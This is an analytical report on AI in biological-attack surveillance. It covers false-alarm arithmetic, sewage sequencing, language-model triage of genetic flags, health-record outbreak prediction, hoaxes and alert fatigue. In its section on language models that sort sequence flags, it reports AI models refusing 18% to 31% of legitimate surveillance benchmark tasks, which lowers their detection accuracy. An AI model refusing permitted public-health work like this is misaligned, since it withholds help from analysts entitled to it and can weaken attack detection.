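Intelligence can change the meaning of an alarm much more than a general rise in *p* can. Suppose a credible warning puts the probability of an attack in the next week at 5%. During that week, the example system would produce on average 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01 true alarms and 0.19 false ones, so about one alarm in 20 would be real. Further evidence with a likelihood ratio of only about two would then justify the $5 billion response.

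With the 5% warning, the probability of an attack that week is about 870 times what it would be at a *p* of 0.3% a year. AI's effect in the earlier comparison is only fivefold, but it lasts all year. The Bay Area chart already allows for such temporary changes. An alarm counts as more serious if there has been a recent bioterrorism incident or credible threat, or if the FBI has designated a special event near the sampler.

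A temporary threat can also justify protection that would be too expensive all year. According to DHS estimates that GAO analyzed, BioWatch costs $85 million a year with one filter collection a day and $205 million with three. The difference is about $2.3 million a week. Suppose the example system could add collections at the same cost, and finding an attack sooner would avert another $5 billion in losses. The expected benefit would be $50 million in the week of the warning. Over an ordinary year, it would be only $3 million at a *p* of 0.3% and $15 million at 1.5%, far less than the $120 million the added collections would cost.

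But a city may not be able to expand its laboratory work at a week's notice. Bay Area officials considered collecting filters more often after an alarm, but decided against it because of the technology and limited laboratory capacity. Dzenitis proposed letting operators of automated sensors change the sampling period remotely, from one to 24 hours.

Special events can raise the false-alarm rate as well as the threat. The 2008 alarm in Denver came from a temporary Secret Service sampler near an area full of satellite trucks. A tree 12 yards away attracted squirrels, which can carry tularemia, and people and vehicles could stir up dust. State officials said they would not have put the sampler there. None of the state's own samplers tested positive, and hospitals appeared to have no unusual cases.

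Warnings as strong as the one in the example must also be rare if they are accurate. If one warning in 20 precedes an attack and *p* is 0.3% a year, such warnings can come no more than once every 17 years on average, even if one precedes every attack. If *p* is 1.5%, they can come as often as about once every three years. Many attacks may come without warning. The Institute of Medicine and National Research Council thought it quite likely that an attack could occur without any meaningful intelligence, so officials should not dismiss an alarm merely because nobody has reported a threat.

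## How AI analysis could reduce false alarms and missed attacks

Intelligence warnings are rare, so better analysis of the system's data is usually the only way to make an alarm more informative. AI might recognize harmless signals before they reach officials, which would lower *F*, or detect faint signals that existing software misses, which would raise *s*. For the example system, raising *s* is worth much more than lowering *F*.

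### What better analysis is worth

| Change to the example system | *F* | *s* | Break-even probability | Chance that an alarm is real, *p* = 0.3% | Chance that an alarm is real, *p* = 1.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0.20 | 1.1% | 1 in 16,700 | 1 in 3,300 |
| Fewer false alarms | 1 | 0.20 | 1.01% | 1 in 1,700 | 1 in 330 |
| Fewer false alarms, more missed attacks | 1 | 0.15 | 1.35% | 1 in 2,200 | 1 in 450 |
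| More attacks caught | 10 | 0.30 | 0.73% | 1 in 11,100 | 1 in 2,200 |

Cutting false alarms from ten a year to one saves $9 million out of a yearly total cost of $110 million, so the break-even probability barely changes. If the software that removes them costs $9 million a year to run, there is no net saving.

A filter may also discard real alarms. If it cuts *s* from 0.2 to 0.15, the break-even probability is higher than without the filter. To avoid this increase, the filter would have to keep the alarms for about 92% of the attacks that the system now catches.

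However, a city should accept a filter that misses some attacks if false alarms are very expensive. If one in 500 leads to a mistaken mass response, break-even without a filter is 2.1%, as in the previous section. The filter lowers it to 1.11%, or to 1.48% if it also cuts *s* to 0.15.

Fewer false alarms also make each remaining alarm about ten times as likely to be real. At a *p* of 0.3%, one alarm would justify spending up to $30 million instead of $3 million, enough to cover the $10 million of wider precautions in the previous section. A mass response would still require further evidence, but the combined likelihood ratio of that evidence would have to be about 185 instead of 1,850.

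Officials might also take the alarms more seriously. In the example, *B* is based on officials acting in time after half of all detections. If a better record raised that share to 60%, *B* would rise to $60 billion and break-even would fall to 0.84%, a far bigger improvement than the $9 million saving produces. This effect is plausible, but no one has measured it.

Catching more attacks helps most, but better analysis alone could not raise a rooftop network's *s* to 0.3. In the invented chain from release to detection, analysis affects only whether the laboratory can recognize the organism and whether it reports in time. Even if the laboratory always did both, *s* would be only 0.28. A larger gain would require more samplers or other kinds of data, such as sewage and hospital records. Most of the AI work uses these other kinds of data.

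### From data to alarm

In each of the three main uses of AI, a model scores the data, the system flags scores that cross a threshold, and a person decides whether to raise an alarm.

| Step | Genetic sequences | Illness counts | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Reads from sewage or nasal swabs | Diagnoses, prescriptions and test orders, by place and day | News, social media posts, clinical notes, earlier alerts |
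| Model | Matching software, or a model trained on sequences | A model of the number of cases expected in normal conditions | A language model |
| Score | How badly a read fits known or ordinary sequences | How far the count exceeds the prediction | Estimated probability of an outbreak |
| Example of a threshold | The same odd sequence appears twice | Chance would produce such a cluster less than once a century | The probability exceeds a chosen level |
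| Human check | An analyst reconstructs more of the genome | An epidemiologist reviews cases and orders tests | An epidemiologist checks the original source |

### Flagging engineered viruses

The best-documented sequence-analysis system belongs to SecureBio's detection team, which was called the Nucleic Acid Observatory until March 2026. Its software looks for *chimeric* reads, which match a known human virus for only part of their length. A gene inserted into a virus produces such reads at the junction where the gene joins the viral genome. Laboratory processing can also join unrelated fragments by accident, but seldom at exactly the same point twice, so the software flags a junction only after it has appeared at least twice.

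The Nucleic Acid Observatory's *Detecting Genetically Engineered Viruses* (2024) describes running detection software on 35 billion read pairs from real sewage. The software flagged 14 sets of reads. Eight were accidental joins between gut viruses and bacterial material, and five resulted from gaps in the reference databases. The last was an HIV-derived vector, a common laboratory tool for inserting genes into cells. The software correctly identified it as engineered, but it was not an attack, so all 14 were false alarms in the sense used here.

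The team estimated that reading 25 billion pairs a week would cost about $1.5 million a year. At the same flag rate, that volume would produce about ten flags a week. Sewage data from a second laboratory, in California, produced 64 flags from 25 billion pairs. Many came from one kind of processing error that the software did not yet exclude. An analyst can dismiss most such flags at a desk, so they cost far less than the example's $1 million. They count toward *F* only if the analyst fails to dismiss them.

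To measure sensitivity, the team first simulated engineered versions of 35 human viruses. The software flagged 1.2% of the reads from these viruses and 0.003% of the reads from unaltered ones. The 1.2% figure is low mainly because few reads cross a junction. The software flagged 71% of the reads that a simple model predicted it should be able to flag.

A test with planted signals gave slightly better results. In the Nucleic Acid Observatory's *Testing Genetic Engineering Detection with Spike-Ins* (2024), collaborators at the University of Missouri added three types of engineered viral particle to separate portions of one sewage sample. The software flagged 79% to 89% of the reads that crossed a junction and no reads in the untreated portion. In the portion with the weakest signal, only 329 of 668 million read pairs came from the added particles. Eight of those pairs crossed a junction, and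 the software flagged seven.

The planted test shows that the software works on real sewage, but all three particles were derived from HIV. Because the experimenters chose how much to add, the test does not show how many people would have to be infected before the software detected a virus. The team estimated that with a simulation, which assumed that people shed the virus as they shed SARS-CoV-2. With 25 billion read pairs a week, the median simulated run detected the virus after 0.2% of the local population had caught it, or 2,000 people in a city of a million. In one run in ten, at least 0.5% had caught it before detection.

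The method also looks for only one sign of engineering, a type of junction that unmodified viruses don't have. Ordinary matching against databases has to find those viruses. The team withheld its code because the details could help someone avoid detection, but withholding it also makes the results harder for outsiders to check.

### Reconstructing a genome around a flag

A flagged read is usually 100 to 300 genetic letters, or *bases*, long, which is too short to identify the organism. SecureBio's *outward assembly* software starts from the flagged junction, finds other reads that overlap it, joins them into a longer sequence and then uses that sequence to search again.

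*Evaluating Outward Assembly on a Surprising Junction* (Fields, 2025) describes a real investigation whose answer later became known. The software had flagged a piece of SARS-CoV-2 joined to a synthetic sequence. Searching 22 billion read pairs took 113 minutes and about $19 of computing, with the first partial result after 30 minutes. The search recovered 959 bases of the synthetic part. These were 99.4% identical to a plasmid, a small ring of DNA, that the sequencing laboratory had been using, so the flag was almost certainly due to contamination.

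This is only one case, but it shows that reconstruction can be quick and cheap enough to run on every serious flag. Other engineered sequences the system has found were also harmless. SecureBio's *Scaling a robust approach to pathogen early warning* mentions an altered version of cytomegalovirus (a common human virus) that came from vaccine development at a site the network covers.

Collecting, shipping and sequencing samples takes far longer than analyzing them. SecureBio reported that the network's best time from taking a sample to notifying a health department was seven days, for a measles detection in March 2026. SecureBio's *Building a Three Day Early Warning* (2026) describes a $17.2 million project, funded by the OpenAI Foundation, to cut the time from 14 days to three. If infections double every four days, they grow nearly sevenfold in the 11 days this would save. Most of the saving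 would come from better transport, laboratory automation and computing arrangements rather than better AI models.

The same network had detected measles 21 times by March 2026, at least once from what appeared to be a single case among more than a million people. These detections are better evidence than a simulation because the infections were real. But they can't be used to calculate the network's sensitivity, because nobody has counted the measles cases it missed.

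### Language models that sort sequence flags

As SecureBio sequenced more sewage, its software risked flagging more reads than its reviewers could check. SecureBio now gives each flagged read to a leading language model, along with the software's notes on the read, a search tool for genetic databases, and written criteria for judging it. The model settles the clear cases and people examine the rest. SecureBio says this has cut human review by about 80%.

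If the model dismisses 80% of the false flags and none of the true ones, the odds that a remaining flag is real rise fivefold. If it also dismisses a quarter of the true ones, the odds rise 3.75-fold and the system misses more attacks. SecureBio did not report how often the model wrongly dismisses a flag, so the 80% measures how much work the model saves but doesn't show how accurate it is.

A benchmark suggests that wrong dismissals are a serious risk. *BioSecBench-Surveillance* (Bhasin, Flyangolts and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 100 tasks like those surveillance analysts do, using both real sequencing data and simulated reads, and left the agents to choose their own methods. The test covered 16 combinations of a model and the software that gives it tools, and the best combination was correct on about half of its gradable attempts.

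The agents did worst at *anomaly detection*, here meaning noticing an unexpected organism without being told what to look for. They averaged a 20% success rate on these ten tasks, although the best combination reached 52%. Bhasin and colleagues found that the agents often dismissed a dangerous organism as background when it was present in small amounts. On genetic engineering tasks, the agents averaged 35%, usually noticing the engineering but getting its type or location wrong.

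SecureBio's task is narrower than these, because the software has already flagged the suspicious read and the criteria tell the model how to judge it. A model could do that well and still be poor at finding anomalies unaided. SecureBio could measure how often the model wrongly dismisses engineered reads by planting some among the real flags.

AI companies' safeguards also limit how useful their models are for detection. Anthropic's models refused between 18% and 31% of the benchmark's tasks, depending on the setup. LatchBio's *We can detect new pathogens in days*, a later test of agents that characterize new pathogens, found that Claude Opus 5 was right on 50.3% of the tasks it did not refuse, but on only 42.3% of all tasks when refusals counted as failures. Filters that lower *p* by blocking attackers can therefore also lower *s*, unless developers give surveillance teams separate access.

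### Models trained on sewage

Chimera detection depends on a list of known viruses. A *foundation model*, which learns general patterns from a very large dataset, might instead learn what ordinary sewage looks like and flag whatever doesn't fit. *METAGENE-1* (Liu, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2025) describes such a model, trained on more than 1.5 trillion bases from US wastewater. This genome language model has 7 billion parameters and learned by predicting the next piece of a genetic sequence.

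A read's score is the model's *loss*, a measure of how badly the model predicted the sequence. Liu and colleagues set the threshold at 3. Wastewater reads had an average loss of 1.24, while human, mouse and random sequences averaged between 5.2 and 5.8. The resulting *F1 scores*, which combine sensitivity and predictive value into one number with a maximum of 1, ranged from 0.91 to 0.94.

These scores are much too low for routine use. The losses suggest that nearly all the foreign sequences were above the threshold. If so, the F1 scores imply that roughly 11% to 20% of the ordinary wastewater reads were also above it. At that rate, the model would flag more than 100 million reads in a week's output of a billion. The ordinary reads also came from the model's training data, and new samples could be harder for it to predict.

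The test also didn't include a real or simulated outbreak. Mouse DNA is unusual in this dataset but harmless, and a new human virus might resemble the viruses already in sewage more closely than mouse DNA does. About 41% of the reads in the training data matched no known organism, so an unfamiliar sequence is not in itself a sign of a threat.

In a separate test, Liu and colleagues trained the model further to distinguish reads of human-infecting viruses from other reads. It scored an average of 93 on a scale where guessing gives 0 and perfect answers give 100, which was better than earlier genomic models. If half of the test reads came from such viruses, that score corresponds to errors on about 3.5% of reads. At that rate, the model would misclassify about 35 million of a billion sewage reads. Judging by earlier wastewater studies, only 3,000 to 18,000 of those billion reads would come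 from human viruses. The test labels also came from matches with known viruses, so the test measured only how well the model recognizes familiar ones.

Grimm's *Scaling Pathogen Detection with Metagenomics* proposes a national system that would use an anomaly model only as the first step, to reduce billions of reads a day to a few hundred. Another model would then predict the shape of the protein that each remaining read encodes. This could show, for example, that a read matching no known virus encodes a protein that closely resembles the one influenza uses to enter cells. An AI agent would run further checks, and a person would examine the reads that were left.

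The proposal would cost about $100 million a year, the same as the example system. Its first step would have to wrongly flag fewer than one ordinary read in a million, an error rate more than 100,000 times lower than the METAGENE-1 test implies. The first step could be somewhat less selective, but only if the later checks were cheap enough to run on many more reads.

### Predicting normal illness counts

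To flag a rise in illness, software needs an estimate of the normal level. EARS C1, an older method that is still widely used, calculates the average and standard deviation (how much daily counts typically vary) over the previous seven days. If a hospital averaged 40 fever visits a day with a standard deviation of 5, a threshold of three standard deviations above the average would flag any day with more than 55 visits. *Ensemble-labeling of infectious disease time series to evaluate early warning systems* uses EARS C1 as the baseline for newer models because it doesn't need to be trained on past outbreaks.

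Existing outbreak detection systems have a mixed record for AI to improve on. *Effectiveness of dynamic epidemic intelligence networks for early detection and intervention* (Zhang, 2026) combined results from 34 studies of systems in real use, most of them older and without modern AI. The systems detected about 91% of established outbreaks, but only 30% of Ebola outbreaks. About 36% of their alerts corresponded to real outbreaks (95% interval: 14% to 66%). That share is thousands of times higher than the example system's because it includes natural outbreaks, which are common.

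The most informative recent evaluation is *AI-Enabled Diagnostic Prediction within Electronic Health Records to Enhance Biosurveillance* (Goncalves, Cadena Pico and colleagues, 2025), which used the records of 4.5 million Kaiser Permanente patients in Northern California. Its models used a year of each patient's history, including test orders, prescriptions, vital signs and clinical notes, to predict what doctors would eventually diagnose. To identify cases earlier, the system counted a patient as a case once their score for a disease exceeded that disease's threshold, without waiting for a doctor to record the diagnosis.

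A second program searched the combined counts for clusters in space and time. For each possible cluster, it compared how probable the counts would be with and without an outbreak. It raised an alarm if chance alone would produce a cluster that strong at most once in 100 years.

Goncalves and colleagues tested the system day by day on data from 2014 to 2022, using only the information available at the time. Adding AI predictions let it detect 41 of 123 outbreaks between one and 24 days sooner than it did with confirmed diagnoses alone, but gained no time on the other 82. With the predictions, the system produced an average of 1.33 false outbreaks a year.

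This is stronger evidence than a simulation because the patients and clusters were real. But the 1.33 false outbreaks a year were in one health system, and a national network with the same rate per patient would have about 100. The method also needs enough past cases of a disease to learn from, and there are very few for the diseases that attackers might cause. The models partly compensate for this by also predicting vague diagnoses, such as an unspecified respiratory disease.

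Finding outbreaks sooner does not reveal which ones are attacks. The 123 outbreaks amount to about 14 a year, and each correct alert about an outbreak counts as a false alarm for a system meant to detect attacks. Better outbreak detection could therefore increase *F*, even though doctors would find the alerts useful.

*Tactical vs. strategic*, a study of dengue fever in Bangladesh, shows that a model with a low false-alarm rate can still miss outbreaks. It compared several models that forecast cases one month ahead and flagged outbreak months. The table gives each model's *precision*, the share of its flags that were right, and *recall*, the share of outbreak months it flagged.

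| Model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| SARIMAX, a traditional statistical model of trends and seasons | 0.886 | 0.824 |
| Prophet, a forecasting program | 0.923 | 0.130 |
| Attention-LSTM, a neural network | 1.000 | 0.124 |

Every flag from the neural network was correct, but it missed 88% of the outbreak months. SARIMAX missed only 18%, and about one in nine of its flags was false. Yet SARIMAX was the worst of the models at forecasting the total number of cases, so accurate forecasts do not guarantee useful alarms.

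Prophet and the neural network may have failed mainly because of where the researchers set the thresholds. Prophet would score a random outbreak month higher than a random ordinary month about 87% of the time, which suggests that a lower threshold would have caught more outbreaks. Buyers of such a system should therefore ask what share of outbreaks it detects at the threshold the operator will use.

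### Reading reports and sorting alerts

News stories and social media posts sometimes mention an outbreak before official reports do, but there are far too many for people to read. A language model can read each one, estimate the probability that it describes a real outbreak, and identify the disease, the place and the number of people affected. An epidemiologist then reads those with a probability above a set threshold.

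*Use of Large Language Models to Classify Epidemiological Characteristics* tested this approach on real and artificial posts about conjunctivitis, an eye infection. The researchers generated the artificial posts from templates, so they knew the right answers and could easily measure errors, but these posts are more predictable than what real people write.

Language models are not always better than simpler tools. *A Bayesian latent class analysis approach for assessing the accuracy* compared a language model with a keyword filter on 443 Canadian tweets about Covid-19 measures. The two had similar sensitivity and specificity for every topic except vaccination, where the language model was more sensitive. The language model had a clearer advantage in identifying attitudes toward the measures, which requires interpretation. It identified more than 60% of the posts expressing each attitude, while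 an older neural network found fewer than half of those in favor or against.

A classifier with high accuracy can still produce many false alarms. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence for Infectious Disease Surveillance, Diagnosis, and Prognosis*, a review, cites a neural network that classified web-surveillance documents with 88% accuracy. If one document in 1,000 described a new outbreak and the network misclassified relevant and irrelevant documents at the same rate, it would flag more than 130 irrelevant documents for each relevant one.

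AI can also sort alerts from other systems. China's national monitoring system for foodborne disease produced many false reports of suspected outbreaks. According to *Applications of Artificial Intelligence in the Control of Infectious Diseases*, researchers trained an XGBoost model, which combines many decision trees, to distinguish real outbreaks from false alarms. The model estimates the probability that each alert is real, so officials can adjust their response accordingly.

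Such a model can learn from thousands of foodborne outbreaks, but there are almost no real attacks to learn from. Small tests also provide too little data. In *Utility of a Large Language Model for Identifying Central Line-Associated Bloodstream Infections*, Rodriguez-Nava, Egoryan and colleagues (2025) gave a language model the records of 40 flagged hospital patients, 20 with the infection and 20 without it. Even if the model had correctly classified all 20 patients without the infection, its false-positive rate could still be as high as 14%. That rate might be acceptable when half of the flags are real, but a test with so few patients could not establish the specificity that officials need for attack alarms.

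### Combining sources that share errors

Two mediocre sources of evidence can be much stronger together, because their likelihood ratios multiply if they are independent. Suppose a sewage monitoring system and a hospital monitoring system would each raise a flag in the week after 50% of attacks and in 1% of ordinary weeks. A flag from either system has a likelihood ratio of 0.5 / 0.01 = 50. If the systems are independent, both raise flags after 25% of attacks and in 0.01% of ordinary weeks, so two flags together have a likelihood ratio of 0.25 / 0.0001 = 2,500.

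Now suppose that a tenth of each system's false flags have a cause that also sets off the other system, such as an unusual wave of natural illness. Both systems then raise flags in about 0.11% of ordinary weeks, and the combined ratio falls to about 230. If half of the false flags have a shared cause, the ratio falls to 50, and the second flag adds no evidence.

*Combining digital data streams and epidemic networks for real time outbreak detection* (2025) describes LRTrend, a method that detects rising trends better than related methods do, partly because it combines several data sources and regions. But the researchers caution that people with influenza search the internet for much the same things as people with Covid-19. Several symptom-based sources could therefore rise together because of a disease other than the one being tracked.

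SecureBio's sewage data show how quickly the benefit of requiring repeated sightings shrinks. When the software flagged every suspicious junction at first sight, it produced about 12,000 flags. Requiring a second sighting reduced them to 14, because most accidental joins are random and do not recur. Requiring a third reduced them only to four. Three of those four came from gaps in the databases, which would cause the same error however many times the sequence appeared.

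Requiring each additional sighting also delays detection or makes it more expensive. The team estimated that requiring two sightings instead of one would roughly double the sequencing needed. The sightings must be independent. Laboratory copying can produce several identical reads from one fragment, and Fields warns against counting these duplicates as separate sightings.

The operator also has to decide how to combine the two sources into one alarm. In the invented example with independent systems, requiring both to raise a flag nearly eliminates false alarms but cuts the share of attacks detected from 50% to 25%. Accepting a flag from either raises the share to 75% but nearly doubles the false alarms. Adding up the strength of the evidence from both usually works better than either rule, because a very strong signal from one source can raise an alarm alone, while a weak signal needs support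 from the other.

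## How AI could create new false alarms

AI makes each test cheaper to analyze, so operators of detection systems can afford to run many more. More tests produce more false alarms by chance, even if each test is as accurate as before. Broader tests also pick up more things that are unusual but harmless. AI helps people fabricate evidence of outbreaks, too. Staff may believe a model that is wrong, or stop reading its alerts.

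### Many tests at once

A system that ran 1,000 tests a day, one for each pairing of a symptom with a district, would run 365,000 tests a year. If each test had a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000, the system would produce about 36 false alarms a year. To keep the total at the example system's ten, each test would need a stricter threshold that lowered its false-alarm rate to 1 in 36,500, and the system would then miss more attacks.

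Large health-monitoring systems already raise far more alarms than this. Each day, Public Health England tested more than 12,000 sets of health data for unusual rises, which set off about 100 alarms. *Machine learning to refine decision making within a syndromic surveillance service* (Lake, Colón-González and colleagues, 2019) reports that epidemiologists judged about one in 1,000 of the 67,505 alarms from August 2013 to October 2015 to be of public health importance, and another six in 1,000 to be worth monitoring. *What Can You Really Do with 35,000 Statistical Alerts a Week Anyways?* (Coletta and Zhou, 2019) describes a US national system that produced that many alerts. Both systems used conventional statistics, so they show the effect of monitoring more data, which AI makes easier, and not the effect of AI itself.

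Requiring several signals at once prevents fewer false alarms than it seems to if the software accepts any combination of them. Pollanen (2025), in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, considers a system that checks a million innocent people against 1,000 indicators of suspicious behavior. Each indicator has a 0.5% chance of matching an innocent person. The chance that anybody matches 15 indicators chosen in advance is effectively zero. But the average person matches five of the 1,000, and about 226 people in the million match at least 15 of any kind.

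Raising the requirement from 15 matches to 20 would cut the false alerts to fewer than one. Doubling the number of indicators to 2,000 would then raise the false alerts to about 3,450. The same arithmetic applies to software that searches health data for unusual combinations, so its threshold has to rise whenever someone adds data. The calculation assumes that matches are independent, but signals that tend to occur together, as many do in a flu season, produce large coincidences more often.

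### Harmless novelty

Pathogen-agnostic detection has to respond to unfamiliar sequences, and nearly all of them are harmless. By July 2025, SecureBio's software for detecting engineered viruses had processed 892 billion read pairs and flagged 413 sets of reads for people to review, according to the Nucleic Acid Observatory's *NAO Updates, July 2025* (2025). Most were errors that the software could not yet exclude, but 43 were real engineered sequences with a harmless origin, which the team calls *benign positives*. At the same rate, a program reading 25 billion pairs a week would find about 60 benign positives a year.

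Better software could remove most of the errors but not the benign positives, which are correctly flagged as engineered. Somebody has to find out who made each sequence and why, as SecureBio did when it traced an altered cytomegalovirus to vaccine development. A register of engineered sequences in legitimate use would speed up this work, but companies may not want to disclose unpublished designs. A match would show that the sequence has a legitimate use, but the detected copy could still have come from somewhere else.

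The number of benign positives should grow as biotechnology does, but the evidence is indirect. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites a count of 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries, with almost as many released in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years. One such tool designed working enzymes that share as little as 31% of their sequence with natural ones, so software that matches sequences against databases might not recognize them. The growth in tools doesn't show how many engineered organisms reach sewage, which nobody seems to have measured. SecureBio's record is too short to show a trend. One of its first 14 flags was benign, compared with about one in ten of the later total, a difference that could easily be chance.

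Natural diversity is a problem too. The team tried looking for any sequence that became exponentially more common over time, whether or not it matched a database. In city sewage, so many short sequences fit this pattern that the software struggled to assemble them into longer ones. The team still thought the idea was promising, but turned to methods it could deploy sooner.

Even a familiar organism can cause a false alarm if it turns up in an unexpected place. In 2024, during the bird flu outbreak in US dairy cows, several wastewater sites suddenly detected H5 viruses, the group that includes H5N1. Health departments opened costly investigations into possible human infections. The viruses had come from milk-processing plants and the washing of farm vehicles, according to the Center for Health Security's *Why Metagenomic Surveillance Requires Investment in Decision-making Support, Not Just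 Technology* (2026).

The paper recommends interpreting each result in its local context. Anthrax in the wastewater of Uvalde, Texas, is unsurprising because the bacterium lives in the soil there, whereas a detection of Nipah virus in Nashville would probably be a laboratory error. Such knowledge would remove many false alarms with little effort. But officials who readily dismiss an organism as local background may take longer to recognize a real release of it.

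### Hoaxes and invented outbreaks

Biological hoaxes were cheap and common long before generative AI. Hall (2008) reported in *White Powder Scares Cost Law Enforcement Time, Money* that US firefighters and federal agents responded to more than 30,000 incidents involving suspicious powders, liquids or chemicals in the seven years after the 2001 anthrax letters, or about 12 a day. None involved anthrax. Thousands were deliberate hoaxes, including dozens of threatening letters containing baking soda sent by one man. Many of the others were calls from people who had found powder on a countertop or in a mailroom.

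AI makes it easier to produce convincing fake images and documents, and some fakes have already disrupted public services. In December 2025, a picture that was probably AI-generated appeared to show major damage to a railway bridge in Lancaster, England, after a small earthquake. Network Rail, which runs the tracks, closed the bridge for about an hour and a half to inspect it, which delayed 32 trains, according to 1News' *Trains cancelled over AI manipulated photo of damaged UK bridge* (2025). In China, people used AI tools to invent reports of floods and other disasters, which caused panic and disrupted emergency operations (OECD's *AI-Generated Misinformation Causes Public Harm and Disrupts Disaster Response in China* (2026)).

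The documented examples about disease are less serious. During a hantavirus outbreak linked to a cruise ship in 2026, Alethea, a company that tracks disinformation, found a TikTok video with an AI-generated map showing dozens of outbreak clusters. There were fewer than ten actual cases at the time. Alethea did not describe any effect on health officials.

Language models can also mistake an invented disease for a real one. In early 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström of the University of Gothenburg and her team published two fake studies of "bixonimania," an invented eye condition. By April, several leading chatbots were describing it as real. Some scientists cited the studies, even though at least one of the studies stated "This entire paper is made up" (Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*). The digital health site DHInsights describes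 another test, in which language models accepted false medical claims 32% of the time, and 47% of the time when the claim appeared in a realistic doctor's note. A surveillance system that uses such models to read news and clinical notes could make the same mistake, and might count many copies of one invented report as independent evidence.

There appears to be no public case of an AI-made fake setting off an alarm for a biological attack, or of anyone using AI to corrupt a surveillance system's data. Both are plausible, but so far people have only argued that they could happen. The research is also thin. *Generative AI and health misinformation* (Saeidnia, Jahani and colleagues, 2026) found only 15 suitable empirical studies published between January 2023 and August 2025.

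Menczer (2026) argues in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* that malicious actors can now produce personalized health misinformation at negligible cost, and that institutions rarely see the harm from AI's health advice because nobody outside the platforms records it. The lack of recorded cases is therefore weak evidence that the public has not been harmed. It is somewhat better evidence that there have been no false alarms, because a health department that investigated a fake outbreak would normally have a record of it.

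The main defense is to check a report against other kinds of evidence, since an invented outbreak does not fill hospital beds or put a virus's genetic material into sewage. After the Lancaster incident, a British transport minister said that Network Rail treats such a picture like a phone call from a member of the public (Parallel Parliament's *Railways* (2025)). Staff slow or stop trains and send inspectors while others check cameras, structural sensors and drivers' reports.

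This worked well for a bridge, which an inspector can check within an hour or two. An invented outbreak takes longer to disprove, because laboratories need time to test samples and officials may have to wait out an incubation period. A health department can still start with cheap, easily reversed steps, as Network Rail did.

### Alert fatigue and automation bias

People who receive too many false alarms tend to stop paying attention to alarms, a problem called *alert fatigue*. Coletta and Zhou reported that health staff frequently ignored statistical alerts altogether because there were so many. Far fewer alarms can still be too many if none are real. *Automated surveillance of 911 call data for detection of possible water contamination* describes a system that looked for signs of contaminated drinking water in emergency calls. The system produced 85 alarms in 17 months, about five a month,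 and all were false. Public health officials thought this was too many, so the developers added another filter.

The most detailed account comes from Delphi, a research group at Carnegie Mellon University whose system monitors up to five million health data points a day. *An AI-Based Public Health Data Monitoring System* (Joshi, Gormley and colleagues, 2025) reports that an earlier approach produced tens of thousands of alerts daily. Reviewers stopped using the alerts and searched the data by hand, guided by intuition and news reports, and they missed important events, especially in smaller regions. When the alerts looked uninteresting, reviewers could not tell whether the day was calm or the thresholds were wrong.

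A single alert can also cause trouble if the people who receive it don't understand it. The MetaBridge paper describes a report that reached US public health leaders just before a holiday weekend in 2025. A contractor sequencing city wastewater had found fragments of the SARS-CoV-2 spike protein together with apparently synthetic material, and could not rule out something malicious. The report contained unlabeled diagrams and technical terms but omitted how and why the contractor had collected the sample. Experts took several days to establish that the sequence was a laboratory contaminant.

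The case resembles, and may be, the contamination that Fields reconstructed with less than two hours of computing. Interpreting a result and explaining it to the people in charge can therefore take much longer than analyzing the data. The Center for Health Security warns of both overreaction and paralysis, but considers paralysis the more pressing problem. The center relies on a few cases and interviews, and it wrote the paper to win support for its own proposals, so the paper doesn't establish how common either problem is.

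*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's answer without enough checking. It is a well-known concern wherever people supervise automated systems, but direct evidence from outbreak surveillance is scarce. We can still estimate its possible effect from a simple model that Lake and colleagues trained to predict which of the English alarms epidemiologists would judge important. The best version correctly classified 51.5% of the important alarms. If staff had relied on it completely, they would have overlooked or downgraded almost half of them.

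The model was also trained on the epidemiologists' decisions, not on confirmed outbreaks, so it could reproduce their mistakes. Agreement between the model and an epidemiologist would therefore be weaker evidence than agreement between two independent experts. Lake and colleagues proposed using the model to help specialists, not to replace them.

Suppose that a model in the example system sends an analyst 200 false flags a year, and the analyst checks them and rejects 95%, so ten reach officials. If the analyst starts accepting a tenth of the flags unchecked, 29 reach officials and the break-even probability rises from 1.1% to about 1.3%. If the analyst instead dismisses half of all flags, real and false, without reading them, false alarms fall to five a year, but *s* falls to 0.1 and the break-even probability rises to 2.1%. Ignoring alerts can do more damage than believing too many, because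 a missed attack does so much harm.

### The cost of a mistaken mass response

Most false alarms cost little. New York City's health department once estimated that running its symptom-surveillance system, including routine follow-up of signals, cost $150,000 a year, according to Issues in Science and Technology. A mistaken mass response costs far more. The table adds different kinds of false alarm to the example system.

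| Added false alarms | Added cost per year | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 1.1% |
| 36 a year that an analyst dismisses for $1,000 each | $36,000 | 1.1% |
| 36 a year that cost $1 million each | $36 million | 1.46% |
| One mistaken $5 billion response every 50 years | $100 million | 2.1% |
| One mistaken $5 billion response every 20 years | $250 million | 3.6% |

One mistaken mass response costing $5 billion would cost as much as 5,000 false alarms at $1 million each, or five million at $1,000 each. The $5 billion figure is invented but plausible. A metropolitan area that produces $400 billion of goods and services a year would lose up to $5.5 billion in output if it closed completely for five days, though businesses might make up some of the loss later.

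Frequent alarms still matter because each one could lead to an expensive mistake. If all 36 extra alarms reached officials, there would be 46 false alarms a year. If each had a 1 in 500 chance of leading to a mass response, there would be a mistaken response about every 11 years, and break-even would rise to about 6%. In practice, officials who received an alarm almost every week would probably become more cautious. That would make a mistaken response less likely but could also delay the response to a real attack.

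The chance that a false alarm causes a mass response is too small for any operator to measure directly. BioWatch's 149 false alarms through 2014 apparently led to no mass response, but even if each had a 1 in 500 chance of causing one, there was a 74% chance that none would. The record is therefore too short to distinguish a chance of 1 in 500 from 1 in 5,000, a difference worth $90 million a year to the example system. AI could raise the chance by making false evidence more convincing, or lower it by helping officials rule that evidence out sooner.

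### How well the safeguards work

Staged confirmation requires stronger evidence before each more expensive step. *A Bayesian spatio-temporal approach for real-time detection of disease outbreaks* illustrates a simple version, in which software raises an alarm only after the estimated probability of an outbreak has been high for several consecutive days. In the system with 1,000 daily tests, requiring the same test to exceed its threshold on two consecutive days would cut false alarms from 36 a year to about one every 270 years, if the errors were independent. If a tenth of the original false alarms recurred the next day for the same reason, almost four a year would remain.

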